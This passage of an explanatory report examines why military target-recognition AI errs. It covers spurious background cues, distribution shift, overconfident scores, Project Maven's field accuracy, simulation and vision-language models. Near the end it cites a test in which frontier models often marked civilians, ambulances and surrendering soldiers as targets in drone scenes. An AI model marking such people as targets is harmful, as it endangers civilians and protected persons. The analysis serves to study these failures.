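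Civilian researchers routinely test for this kind of error, often with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Barsbey and colleagues treat hair colour as the spurious feature and report accuracy on the group that the model classifies worst. The expectation that military systems make similar errors is based on how training works, not on measurements. Armed forces could measure these errors by comparing false-positive rates between groups in staged footage.

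### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. An alternative, known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: maximum over g of [(1/n_g) × sum of the losses L(w) on the images in group g]

The network's weights are w, and n_g is the number of images in group g. In the rifle and shovel example, the model that uses only the ground has a loss of 0.05 where ground and object agree and 3.0 where they disagree. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, which is 0.20. Worst-group training minimizes the highest group loss, which is 3.0. The model could lower that to 0.69 by giving every image a score of 0.5, but it has to use the object to get any lower.

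*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) compared several remedies on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird's habitat, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a network averaged 93.6% accuracy but scored 74.9% on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. Worst-group training raised that score to 82.2%. A model that used only the background would score 0% on its worst group, so both networks had also learned something about the birds.

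Roder and Schweighofer then removed every image in which bird and background disagreed. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training and 27.6% with worst-group training. The method stopped helping because its formula only includes groups that appear in the data. If the data contain no shovels in scrubland, there is no loss for that group, and a model can do well on every other group by using the ground. The method also requires someone to label the background of every training image. It might do somewhat better than these figures, because the comparison used average accuracy to decide when to stop training.

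Two other changes to training have mixed or limited support. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger training steps made networks less reliant on spurious features. They attribute part of the effect to training examples that break the link between the feature and the label, so the method may also depend on having such examples. Wang and colleagues report that training networks to resist tiny, deliberate alterations to an image can increase their reliance on spurious features, though under some conditions it reduces that reliance.

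### Swapping the background

Background swapping creates the missing combinations of object and background. In Roder and Schweighofer's version, people mark which patches of a few hundred images belong to the object, and a small network learns from these labels to separate object from background in the whole training set. A second network fills the hole that each object leaves. The software then resizes, shifts and rotates the objects and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the class.

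This gave a worst-group accuracy of about 92% on Waterbirds without mismatched images. The next-best method reached 79.1% and needed an exact outline of every bird. Three large pretrained models, tested without training on the dataset, also scored much lower on their worst group than on average.

Waterbirds is a favourable test for the method, because its creators made the dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Drone footage would be harder. At 500 metres each pixel along the shovel's shaft contains mostly grass, and no outline can separate the two. If the software cuts out the whole man instead, the cutout includes his clothes and posture, which remain as predictive as before. In radar images a pasted vehicle also lacks the echoes that nearby trees and walls would have added. Shaya proposes, as later work, testing which kinds of background change help a network most in a new scene.

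Another approach teaches the network where the object is. Of the networks Liu and colleagues tested, the one that did best in new scenes was also trained to mark out the vehicle's pixels. Its accuracy in woodland was only 27.6%, but no other network using the same kind of radar image exceeded 7%.

### Heat maps

Engineers can also try to find out which parts of an image a network used. Belloni and colleagues slid a black square, 11 pixels wide, across a group of MSTAR images in steps of five pixels and mapped the share of vehicles that the network still recognised at each position. Recognition fell most when the square covered the top of the vehicle or the side facing the radar.

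Such maps can help people see what is wrong with a model. In a 2016 experiment that Branwen describes, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. After seeing which parts of the images it used, almost all the participants identified the snow as the cue, and they trusted the classifier much less. People have since retold the experiment as a story about a network that learned the wrong thing by accident.

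It is easy to see that snow behind a wolf is irrelevant, but a heat map that highlights a man's hands doesn't show whether the network used the object, the grip or the sleeves. Hiding one small square of the image at a time can also miss a cue that is spread over the whole background, because covering one patch of grass leaves the rest visible. Belloni and colleagues' maps emphasised the vehicle, yet blacking out all the ground at once cut a similar network's accuracy to a third. To find a cue like that, engineers have to remove or replace the entire background and count the errors.

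## What happens when the battlefield differs from the training data?

The battlefield can differ from the training images in more than its background. Targets may look different, harmless objects may be more common, and some objects may belong to none of the model's classes. Any such difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use is called a distribution shift.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes a United Nations report in which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel calls conflict environments "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and test a system. The article also describes a sensor company's demonstration in October 2020. An executive boasted that the firm's algorithm could tell military vehicles from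 civilian ones, while the video marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets.

### Snow, planting season and an improvised vehicle

Snow changes how a target looks. It covers a tank's hull, softens its edges and brightens the ground around it. The class stays the same, but the images that belong to it do not:

P_train(image | tank) ≠ P_use(image | tank)

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, call this kind of change a covariate shift.

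A farming season changes the proportions of the classes, even if rifles and shovels look the same as before. Suppose half the people with long objects in the training images carried rifles, but in planting season only one in twenty does. The model gives a man scores of 0.9 for "rifle" and 0.1 for "tool". To correct these, engineers multiply each score by the new share of its class divided by the old share, then rescale so that the scores add up to one. "Rifle" becomes 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09, and "tool" becomes 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19. After rescaling, the score for "rifle" is 0.09/0.28, or about 0.32, so a label that used to be right nine times in ten is now right about one time in three. Engineers can make this correction only if somebody knows the new proportions, which armed forces rarely measure.

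An improvised vehicle may not belong to any of the model's classes, which Rainey and colleagues call a semantic shift. Suppose mechanics weld steel plates around a farm tractor so that it can clear mines from a field. If the model's classes are "tank", "armoured personnel carrier" and "truck", all three are wrong, but their scores still add up to 1 and one class scores highest.

In war these changes usually happen together. An army that moves from a desert to a jungle encounters new vegetation, different vehicles and a different mix of people.

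### A missile seen from above

Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff in 2021, described a military example that Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recognition program had performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received images from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

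HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* says the program was looking for a surface-to-air missile. Defense One's version is better evidence because Simpson made the remarks to that outlet. Defense One's article later mentions surface-to-air missiles as an example of something hard to photograph, which may have caused the mix-up.

No published study appears to support the story. Simpson did not name the program or say how many images the test used. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the angle alone. "25 percent" could be the share of missiles that the program found or the share of its labels that were right. The 90% could be its average confidence score or the share of labels that had a high score.

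Controlled experiments make a large drop in accuracy believable. The video models that Xia and colleagues tested on drone footage lost at least half their accuracy when the camera looked steeply down. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in Defense One, traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point. Military archives are prone to this imbalance, and they probably also contain few images of farmers.

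### Maven's record from Somalia to Ukraine

Project Maven has the longest public record of ATR moving from one environment to another, most of it from Katrina Manson's 2026 book and her interviews about it. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), she says developers had first trained the algorithms on scenes from civilian life. The models could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil and a groom's suit, but on drone footage they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, dates the school bus error to Somalia in 2017 and the tree and rock errors to Afghanistan a year later.

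Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the software assessed each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off. This was one reason the operators in Somalia gave up on the software at first. A score that hovers around the threshold would produce this flicker. The team also had to choose how to mark a person on the screen, because a solid blob could cover anything on his shoulder, including a weapon.

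Manson gave some percentages in an interview with The Wire China. Others come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* and Military Times relay.

| Date | Setting | Reported performance | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Afghanistan | About 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Not given | Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Early 2022 | Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
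| Published 2024 | Tests, overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Published 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Military Times |

In the Philippines the objects were different and the background was green instead of dusty yellow. In Ukraine the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell whether a tank had lost its turret, so analysts could not use them to check which tanks were already destroyed.

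These figures don't form a single series because the accounts do not define "accuracy". A figure of 60% could mean that a system finds 60% of tanks or that 60% of its labels are right. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the 84% refers to analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team lacked a general baseline for human performance. Team members also thought the comparison was unfair because software can search far more territory than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person to check.

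That defence depends on how many false alarms the person has to check. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of an area 10 km by 10 km would produce about 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area contained 50 tanks and the software found 30 of them, only about 3% of its detections would be correct.

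Maven has also outperformed people. The review describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a good result for finding a person, but it doesn't measure whether the software could tell a shepherd's staff from a rifle.

No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS writes that the Maven platform's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it quotes that assessment only on how few staff a targeting cell needed, which is a measure of productivity. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The 60% figure is therefore more than two years old and may be too low for familiar conditions today.

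### Changes that people hardly notice

Snow also makes a tank harder for people to see, but other shifts make a network fail on images that a person can still read easily. Gerg and Monga (2022) demonstrated this in *Preliminary Results on Distribution Shift Performance of Deep Networks* using synthetic aperture sonar, which builds images from sound echoes much as SAR does from radar echoes.

Researchers altered sonar images by applying transformations that leave a picture's meaning intact, adding a focusing error common in the type of sonar used, and inserting real targets into real backgrounds in combinations the networks had never seen. The altered images fooled the networks, but human operators could interpret them easily. How well a network performed on these images depended heavily on its design and training.

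Gerg and Monga also found that many of the networks relied almost entirely on low spatial frequencies, meaning broad patches of light and dark instead of fine detail. A change to the sonar can alter these patches across the whole image. This may explain why engineers sometimes have to retrain a network completely after modifying a sonar or the simulator that supplies its training images. It also means an operator can't tell from the clarity of a picture whether the software will classify it correctly.

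### Why the scores stay high

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort the labels into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct labels, and average the gaps:

Calibration error = sum over bins b of (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average score in b|

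Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total number of labels. Suppose Simpson's 90% was the average score. If every label scored 0.90, they would all fall in one bin, and the error would be |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. If the scores were spread over several bins with the same average, the error could be larger but not smaller. An officer who took the scores at face value would expect 10 of every 100 labels to be wrong, when 75 would be.

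The score can stay high because the formula behind it only compares the classes with each other. With two classes, it depends on the difference d between their raw numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose a model separates missile launchers from lorries by a single cue, such as the size of a bright flat surface, and each unit of that cue adds 2.2 to d. A typical launcher in the training images shows one unit and scores 0.90. A lorry's roof seen from overhead shows two units, so d is 4.4 and the lorry scores 0.99 for "launcher". The lorry scores higher than the real launchers because it lies further from anything in the training set. The calculation does not check whether two units ever occurred in training.

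Training also pushes scores towards the extremes. The cross-entropy loss keeps shrinking as the score of the labelled class approaches 1, so a network that already labels every training image correctly can still lower its loss by making the raw numbers behind its scores larger. Unless engineers add images labelled "unknown", training never teaches the network to give every target on the list a low score.

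A shift from the training data can also lower scores. If snow hides the cues the system uses to recognize a tank, the score for "tank" may drop below the threshold. The system then reports nothing, so nobody sees a label that might look suspicious.

### Dividing by a temperature

The usual repair for overconfident scores is temperature scaling. After training, engineers divide every raw number by a constant T before converting the numbers into scores:

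p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(n)/T)]

They choose the value of T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images held back from training. The raw numbers for the man with the shovel were 2.0, 1.3 and 0, which gave scores of 0.61 for "rifle", 0.30 for "tool" and 0.08 for "empty hands". With T = 2, the scores become 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The order stays the same, so the method never corrects a wrong label and only changes how much weight a reader should give it.

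The held-back images used to set the temperature normally come from the same conditions as the training images. Suppose a model with ten classes gives its first choice a score of 0.90 on the familiar oblique view, splits the rest equally among the other nine, and is right 90% of the time. The best temperature is then 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. On the overhead view, the model gives the same scores but is right only 25% of the time. Lowering 0.90 to 0.25 would require a temperature of 4.

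They can't find that value without labelled overhead images. If they applied it everywhere, labels in the oblique view would get scores of 0.25 even though they are right 90% of the time, a gap of 65 points in the other direction. A single temperature can't suit both views. With only two classes, no temperature would work overhead, because the two scores add up to one and the higher can't fall below 0.5.

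### Training on simulated vehicles

Simulation is one way to prepare for conditions that no one has filmed. Software can draw an enemy launcher from any angle, in any season, and every image comes with a correct label. But a network trained on these images may learn features of the simulation that real images lack.

Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images and tested them on real ones. They used SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs MSTAR's real radar images of ten military vehicles with simulated images made to match them. After training on 806 simulated images, the networks identified the vehicles in real images correctly only 11% to 26% of the time, while guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Probably one reason is that the simulated backgrounds were plainer than the real ones.

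Rainey and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated images during training, and accuracy on real images rose to between 73% and 92%. The noise level that worked best severely altered the images. They presume that the noise made the networks depend less on the background and on individual pixels.

To get that gain, the researchers tried different levels of noise and checked each against real images. An earlier team that used the same method on other networks had settled on a much lower level, so the setting doesn't carry over from one network to another. If an armed force has no real images of a new enemy vehicle, it can't choose the noise level this way.

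Changing the radar's viewing angle undid much of the gain. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their average accuracy was 79% on real images taken from 13.5 to 17.5 degrees above the horizontal, but 54% on those taken from about 30 degrees. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the steeper set had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

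The 50 networks varied widely at the steeper angle, where the worst scored 11% and the best 96%, although all had the same design and training images. On new simulated images with the same added noise, all 50 had scored between 88% and 97%, so an engineer who looked only at that test could have picked any of them.

### Refusing unfamiliar images

A system could also decline to label images that it isn't equipped to label. The simplest rule is to reject every label that scores below a threshold, such as 0.8. This rule fails in a case like Simpson's, where wrong labels score 0.90. An out-of-distribution detector uses something other than the label's score to measure how unlike the training data an input is.

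Rainey and colleagues tested a method for flagging unfamiliar images. Just before it computes its class scores, their network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, which the method treats as a position in an abstract space. The method then measures the distance from a new image to the nearest reference image. The reference images here were simulated pictures with the training noise added. The method flags a new image as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds a limit that 99% of the reference images fall within. The table gives the range over four of the networks.

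| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or pure noise | 100% | No correct class |

The method flagged every photograph and every noise image, but its flags were a poor guide to accuracy on the vehicles. For three of the four networks, it flagged most of the clean simulated images, though the networks labelled nearly all of them correctly. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate of the four.

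Within one set of images, the flags gave some indication of which labels were wrong. The best of the four networks labelled 1,173 real images correctly and 172 wrongly. If it had withheld labels for the 432 flagged images, it would have avoided 96 errors, more than half the total, but also lost 336 correct labels. That trade-off might suit a weapon that can wait and look again, but not an analyst with thousands of images to search.

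The same rule is less useful when conditions change further. At the steeper angle, this network would have rejected 109 of 114 images, including 87 it had labelled correctly. The weakest of the four networks would have rejected 100, and it mislabelled 9 of the 14 images it would have accepted as familiar.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that their method can't substitute for a measure of accuracy. They point out that most research on unfamiliar inputs tests only for new classes. For a drone crew, though, a familiar tank in unfamiliar weather is as much of a problem as a new kind of vehicle. Some researchers defend testing only for new classes by arguing that a good classifier should cope with a changed appearance anyway. Rainey and colleagues answer that no such classifier seems to exist yet, and Maven's trouble with snow supports them.

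### New images from the front

The remedy with the best wartime record is to collect images in the new conditions and retrain the algorithms on them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Americans gathered more satellite pictures, including images of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies that supplied the algorithms. Detection scores of 10% to 30% began to recover, Manson told The Wire China, though she didn't say how far. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says the suppliers retrained algorithms overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both can be true, since a training run may take one night while collecting and labelling the images takes weeks.

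Retraining on a single event can also teach a model to rely on a new spurious feature. Pictures of a tank column on a highway also show a road, regular spacing and a direction of travel. A model that learned those cues would do worse on a tank parked under trees. Engineers would have to test for this, because the model would score very well on new pictures of the same column.

According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm needs around 10,000 accurately labelled images. At one minute per image, that is about four weeks of full-time work for one person. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images out of frustration. The US agency that oversees part of the programme now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

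Sometimes usable training images don't exist. Maven's founders had access to several years of old drone footage but couldn't integrate it with current systems. When the team wanted to train an algorithm to find submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

Developers can also keep separate models for separate places. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, a former head of the agency that oversees part of Maven, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the number of Maven models had grown a great deal because developers can tailor them to different situations. A person or another piece of software then has to choose the right model, and in mixed conditions such as a thaw, a model for snow and a model for mud may both do badly.

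The US Army describes the opposite approach, training on images from many environments at once. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the software is meant to find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions. The Army has tried it with an operational unit and plans a flight test at Yuma Proving Ground, in the Arizona desert. The report gives no accuracy figures.

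More data doesn't solve every problem either. A drop of spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt tracking, and the remedy is a second lens. Since 2023 the US has collected many pictures of Chinese ships, and an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the top US general. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". She also told Bateman that ATR had not yet succeeded on the drones the US was developing to find and attack targets by themselves.

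### Camouflage, deception and cleared waters

An enemy also deliberately changes what the sensors see. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. He told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is one company's estimate, and he did not say how he had counted. It fits how recognition models work, since camouflage obscures the outline and contrast that a model learned from exposed vehicles.

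Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, but other forms of deception aim to make a system mislabel an object or to give it false information about its own location. Popular Science describes civilian experiments in which a small alteration to a road sign, or a written label on an object, changed what the software recognised. An ordinary accuracy figure is a poor guide to such cases because it is an average over images that nobody designed to defeat the system. Deception can also endanger bystanders. Holland Michel gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly marks an area as almost free of civilians, leading soldiers to act on the assessment without time to check it.

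Some users respond by limiting where the software makes decisions. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. But his company, like every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times, leaves the final strike to an operator.

Manson heard a related argument about a possible war in the Pacific. If commanders declare a section of the sea a war zone and civilian ships have had time to leave, some planners would accept software that detects a vessel but can't tell which kind it is. They would be relying on the share of vessels in the area that are hostile, rather than on the image, to classify each one. If 99 of the 100 vessels there are hostile, a model that labels every vessel "hostile" is right 99% of the time, but it misclassifies the fishing boat that stayed.

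## Do large vision-language models make fewer such errors?

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so it can label objects that no engineer put on a class list. This removes one cause of the shovel error. Its training images are also far more varied than a military archive, which may make other causes less common. But these models still classify some objects by their surroundings, and most public tests for this problem use animals or everyday scenes. No public test appears to measure how often a current model mistakes a shovel for a rifle in drone footage.

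### Matching a picture with a phrase

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a phrase. As Gupta and Passerone (2025) explain in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, the two networks train jointly, so images and phrases end up in the same abstract space. The training material is pictures with their captions. Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

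similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

To label an image, the user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a shovel", and the software picks whichever of those phrases has the highest similarity to the image. Suppose the image of the man with the shovel has a similarity of 0.27 to "a man with a rifle", 0.26 to "a man with a shovel" and 0.24 to "a man with empty hands". CLIP multiplies these by about 100 and converts them into scores with the same formula as an ordinary network, which gives about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the user had not thought to include the shovel phrase, "a man with a rifle" would score 0.95.

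The wording matters too, because a 0.01 difference in similarity almost triples one score relative to another. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the choice of text strongly affects accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures in CLIP models, some caused by words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others by writing in the picture. "Tank" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a military vehicle or a farm's water tank.

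### Describing a picture in words

Other models write an answer instead of choosing one from a list. According to Gupta and Passerone, LLaVA joins an image network such as CLIP's to a large language model. The language model produces a description one word at a time, and each word depends on the picture and the words before it.

A large vision-language model can answer "a man carrying a shovel" even if nobody has suggested shovels to it. It can also use the rest of the scene, such as a half-dug ditch. But when the image is poor, the model may rely too much on which words usually occur together. After "a soldier in a trench holding a", the most common next word in ordinary text is probably "rifle", although soldiers dig trenches with shovels. The model's answer also has no confidence score unless the software extracts one, so there may be nothing to compare with a threshold.

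Context can remove false positives. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* shows a simpler detector that labelled a student's book as a gun until its developers added the student's posture as an input. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* proposes a two-stage check in which a vision-language model assesses a series of frames and produces a structured security report. Whether this check would clear a labourer with a wooden rod depends partly on how the prompt is worded. If the model is given the detector's label and asked how dangerous the weapon is, the prompt presupposes that there is one.

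### The Draper system

The Draper Laboratory, a non-profit developer of technology for the US government, has built an ATR system around a model that matches boxes in an image with descriptions. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) explains that a user without technical training can define a class just before the system runs by writing a few descriptions, supplying a few example pictures, or both. Adding a class to a conventional network can take days or weeks of retraining. In one demonstration, the system picked out two medical trucks from a row of otherwise similar trucks.

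The main test used colour video from drones flying 8 to 10 m above runways strewn with unexploded munitions. It included 21 layouts with 410 munitions of six types, none of which the model had trained on. The system linked boxes that showed the same object in successive frames and averaged their scores, which helped slightly. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.1.

| Munition | Part of the description | Precision | Recall |
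|---|---|---|---|
| BLU-63 bomblet | Like a silver baseball | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| BLU-26 bomblet | Small and round, like a small rock | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| PTAB-2.5KO bomblet | Brown or silver tube with long fins | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Rockeye bomblet | Orange or blue cylinder with small fins | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| BLU-97 bomblet | Like a long beer can with a cloth napkin attached | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 155 mm artillery shell | Bullet-shaped, olive to brown | 1.00 | 0.28 |

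The average F1 score, weighted by the number of each type, was 0.69. That is a good result for objects the model had never trained on, but the system correctly named only 10 of the 36 artillery shells. Palladino and colleagues explain that a shell has few visible features beyond its shape and colour, so its description also fits other munitions. Rifles and shovels are similarly hard to tell apart at a distance, where "a long thin object held in both hands" describes either one.

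The runways were otherwise empty and the table covers only munitions, so its precision figures appear to count munitions mistaken for other munitions, but not stones or litter mistaken for bombs. The test also did not include people or anything they might carry. Draper chose the underlying model in early 2024 and designed the system so that engineers can swap in a better one, so the scores are a poor guide to what it could do today. Palladino and colleagues call the software ready to deploy and say they have proposals with several Pentagon customers.

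Radar images are less like the pictures these models usually learn from. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a feasibility study in which researchers trained a model to caption radar images of military vehicles. They wrote one simple caption for each type of vehicle, giving its name and qualities. A model can therefore produce a correct caption by recognising the type and repeating the caption it learned, without detecting any of those qualities in the image. The researchers left full testing on new questions to later work.

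### Polar bears on grass

Training on a wide range of images doesn't prevent a model from learning spurious features, because objects in web photographs tend to appear with the same things. Photographs of polar bears usually show snow, and photographs of rifles probably often show uniforms. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test called CounterAnimal from wildlife photographs. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they sorted the pictures by background and kept the backgrounds on which one version of CLIP did best and worst. It identified polar bears correctly in 97.6% of pictures on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

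Other versions of CLIP were also 9 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the unusual backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet, an older collection with fixed classes, lost less accuracy, but the comparison is biased against CLIP because the researchers chose the pictures by looking for its weaknesses. They also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training method offers no extra protection against spurious features, and they got matching results when they trained CLIP further on images with artificial spurious features.

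Researchers dispute how much of the gap comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues cannot account for all of it. For example, a vulture in a tree has folded its wings, so the bird's appearance changes along with the scenery. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) isolates the effect of the background better by placing 33 kinds of object, including warplanes and submarines, in the same set of backgrounds. *From What to How* also reports that CLIP resisted spurious features better than simpler classifiers, and that larger versions did better still.

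Armed forces could bring the problem back by adapting a broad model to their own images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal to test for this. During adaptation each animal appears on only one background, and in most of the test pictures the backgrounds are swapped. A model that relies on the background as a shortcut will fail badly. A model could learn the same shortcut from a military archive in which the armed men stand in scrubland and the farmers in fields.

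### Ski poles without skiing

Models that answer questions about pictures have similar weaknesses. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. With GPT-4o's help, human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading cue. In one type of error, a model mistakes walking with ski poles for skiing, and in another it mistakes two people with their legs close together for people kicking.

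The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue cut the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, and tested 15 models on them. Every model scored below 40.7% on the original pictures, which is what guessing would have scored.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
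| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o scored low on the original pictures because the collection consists of pictures it had already got wrong. The result for o3 is better evidence, since the researchers didn't use that model to choose the pictures. The scores show that broad training had not solved the problem by 2025. All 15 models are now out of date, so the scores don't show how today's models would do.

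The same experiment suggests how much a prompt can matter. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42% when the prompt included a warning about misleading cues and an instruction to describe them first. With only an instruction to reason step by step, it rose to 25%. A prompt could plausibly also make answers worse. For example, "Which of these men has the rifle?" assumes that one of them has it, while "What is he holding?" leaves the answer open. Engineers could measure this effect by asking a model both questions about the same pictures of shovels.

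Further training helped more than prompts did. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated examples of some cues and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%, presumably because the shortcuts often give the right answer. A military user would face the same trade-off, since a man holding something long in a firing position often does have a rifle.

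Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test of more recent models that is closer to targeting. It reports that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets in drone scenes. However, most of the images were generated, and the study did not measure targeting accuracy.

### Small objects and small computers

The CounterAnimal dataset excludes photographs in which the animal doesn't fill most of the frame, but people and objects in drone footage often fill very little of it. Many versions of CLIP shrink an image to 224 pixels across before processing it. In a thermal frame 640 pixels wide, the shovel at 500 m spans 10 pixels, which shrinking reduces to 3.5. One common version then divides the image into squares of 32 pixels, so the man and his shovel could both fit inside a single square. Software can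 avoid the shrinking by cropping the image to the man first, but the shovel still has only the original 10 pixels of detail.

The computer on a drone is another limit. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared versions of CLIP trained on the same set of about two billion pictures. The sizes below are approximate counts of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Version | Parameters | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop |
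|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
| ViT-L/14 | 430 million | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| ViT-H/14 | 1 billion | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 2.5 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |

The smaller versions lost more accuracy when the background changed, so the models that fit most easily on a drone may also be the most easily misled. Better training data can make up for a model's smaller size, however. The 430-million version scored 80.6% on the unusual backgrounds after training on carefully filtered pictures, higher than the largest version in the table. Just adding more pictures didn't reliably help.

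Models that write answers are usually much bigger. TechSpot describes a California demonstration by the startup Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and models with about 10 billion ran on a drone and a ground vehicle. The drone found and destroyed its target. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 20 gigabytes of memory and a 100-billion-parameter model needs 200. Engineers can cut the smaller model to 5 gigabytes by storing each parameter in half a byte. They can also remove parameters that seem to matter little. Palladino and colleagues suggest both steps for small devices. Either could change which errors a model makes, so the compressed version needs its own test.

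A drone could send its pictures to a large model elsewhere, but this requires a radio link, which jamming can cut. A large model is therefore easier to use for giving an analyst a second opinion than for identifying targets in a weapon's last seconds of flight.

### The argument over reliability in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed whether such models are reliable enough to choose targets. In a January strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Albergotti (2026) reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that some people at Anthropic feared the military would trust the models too much before they were ready.

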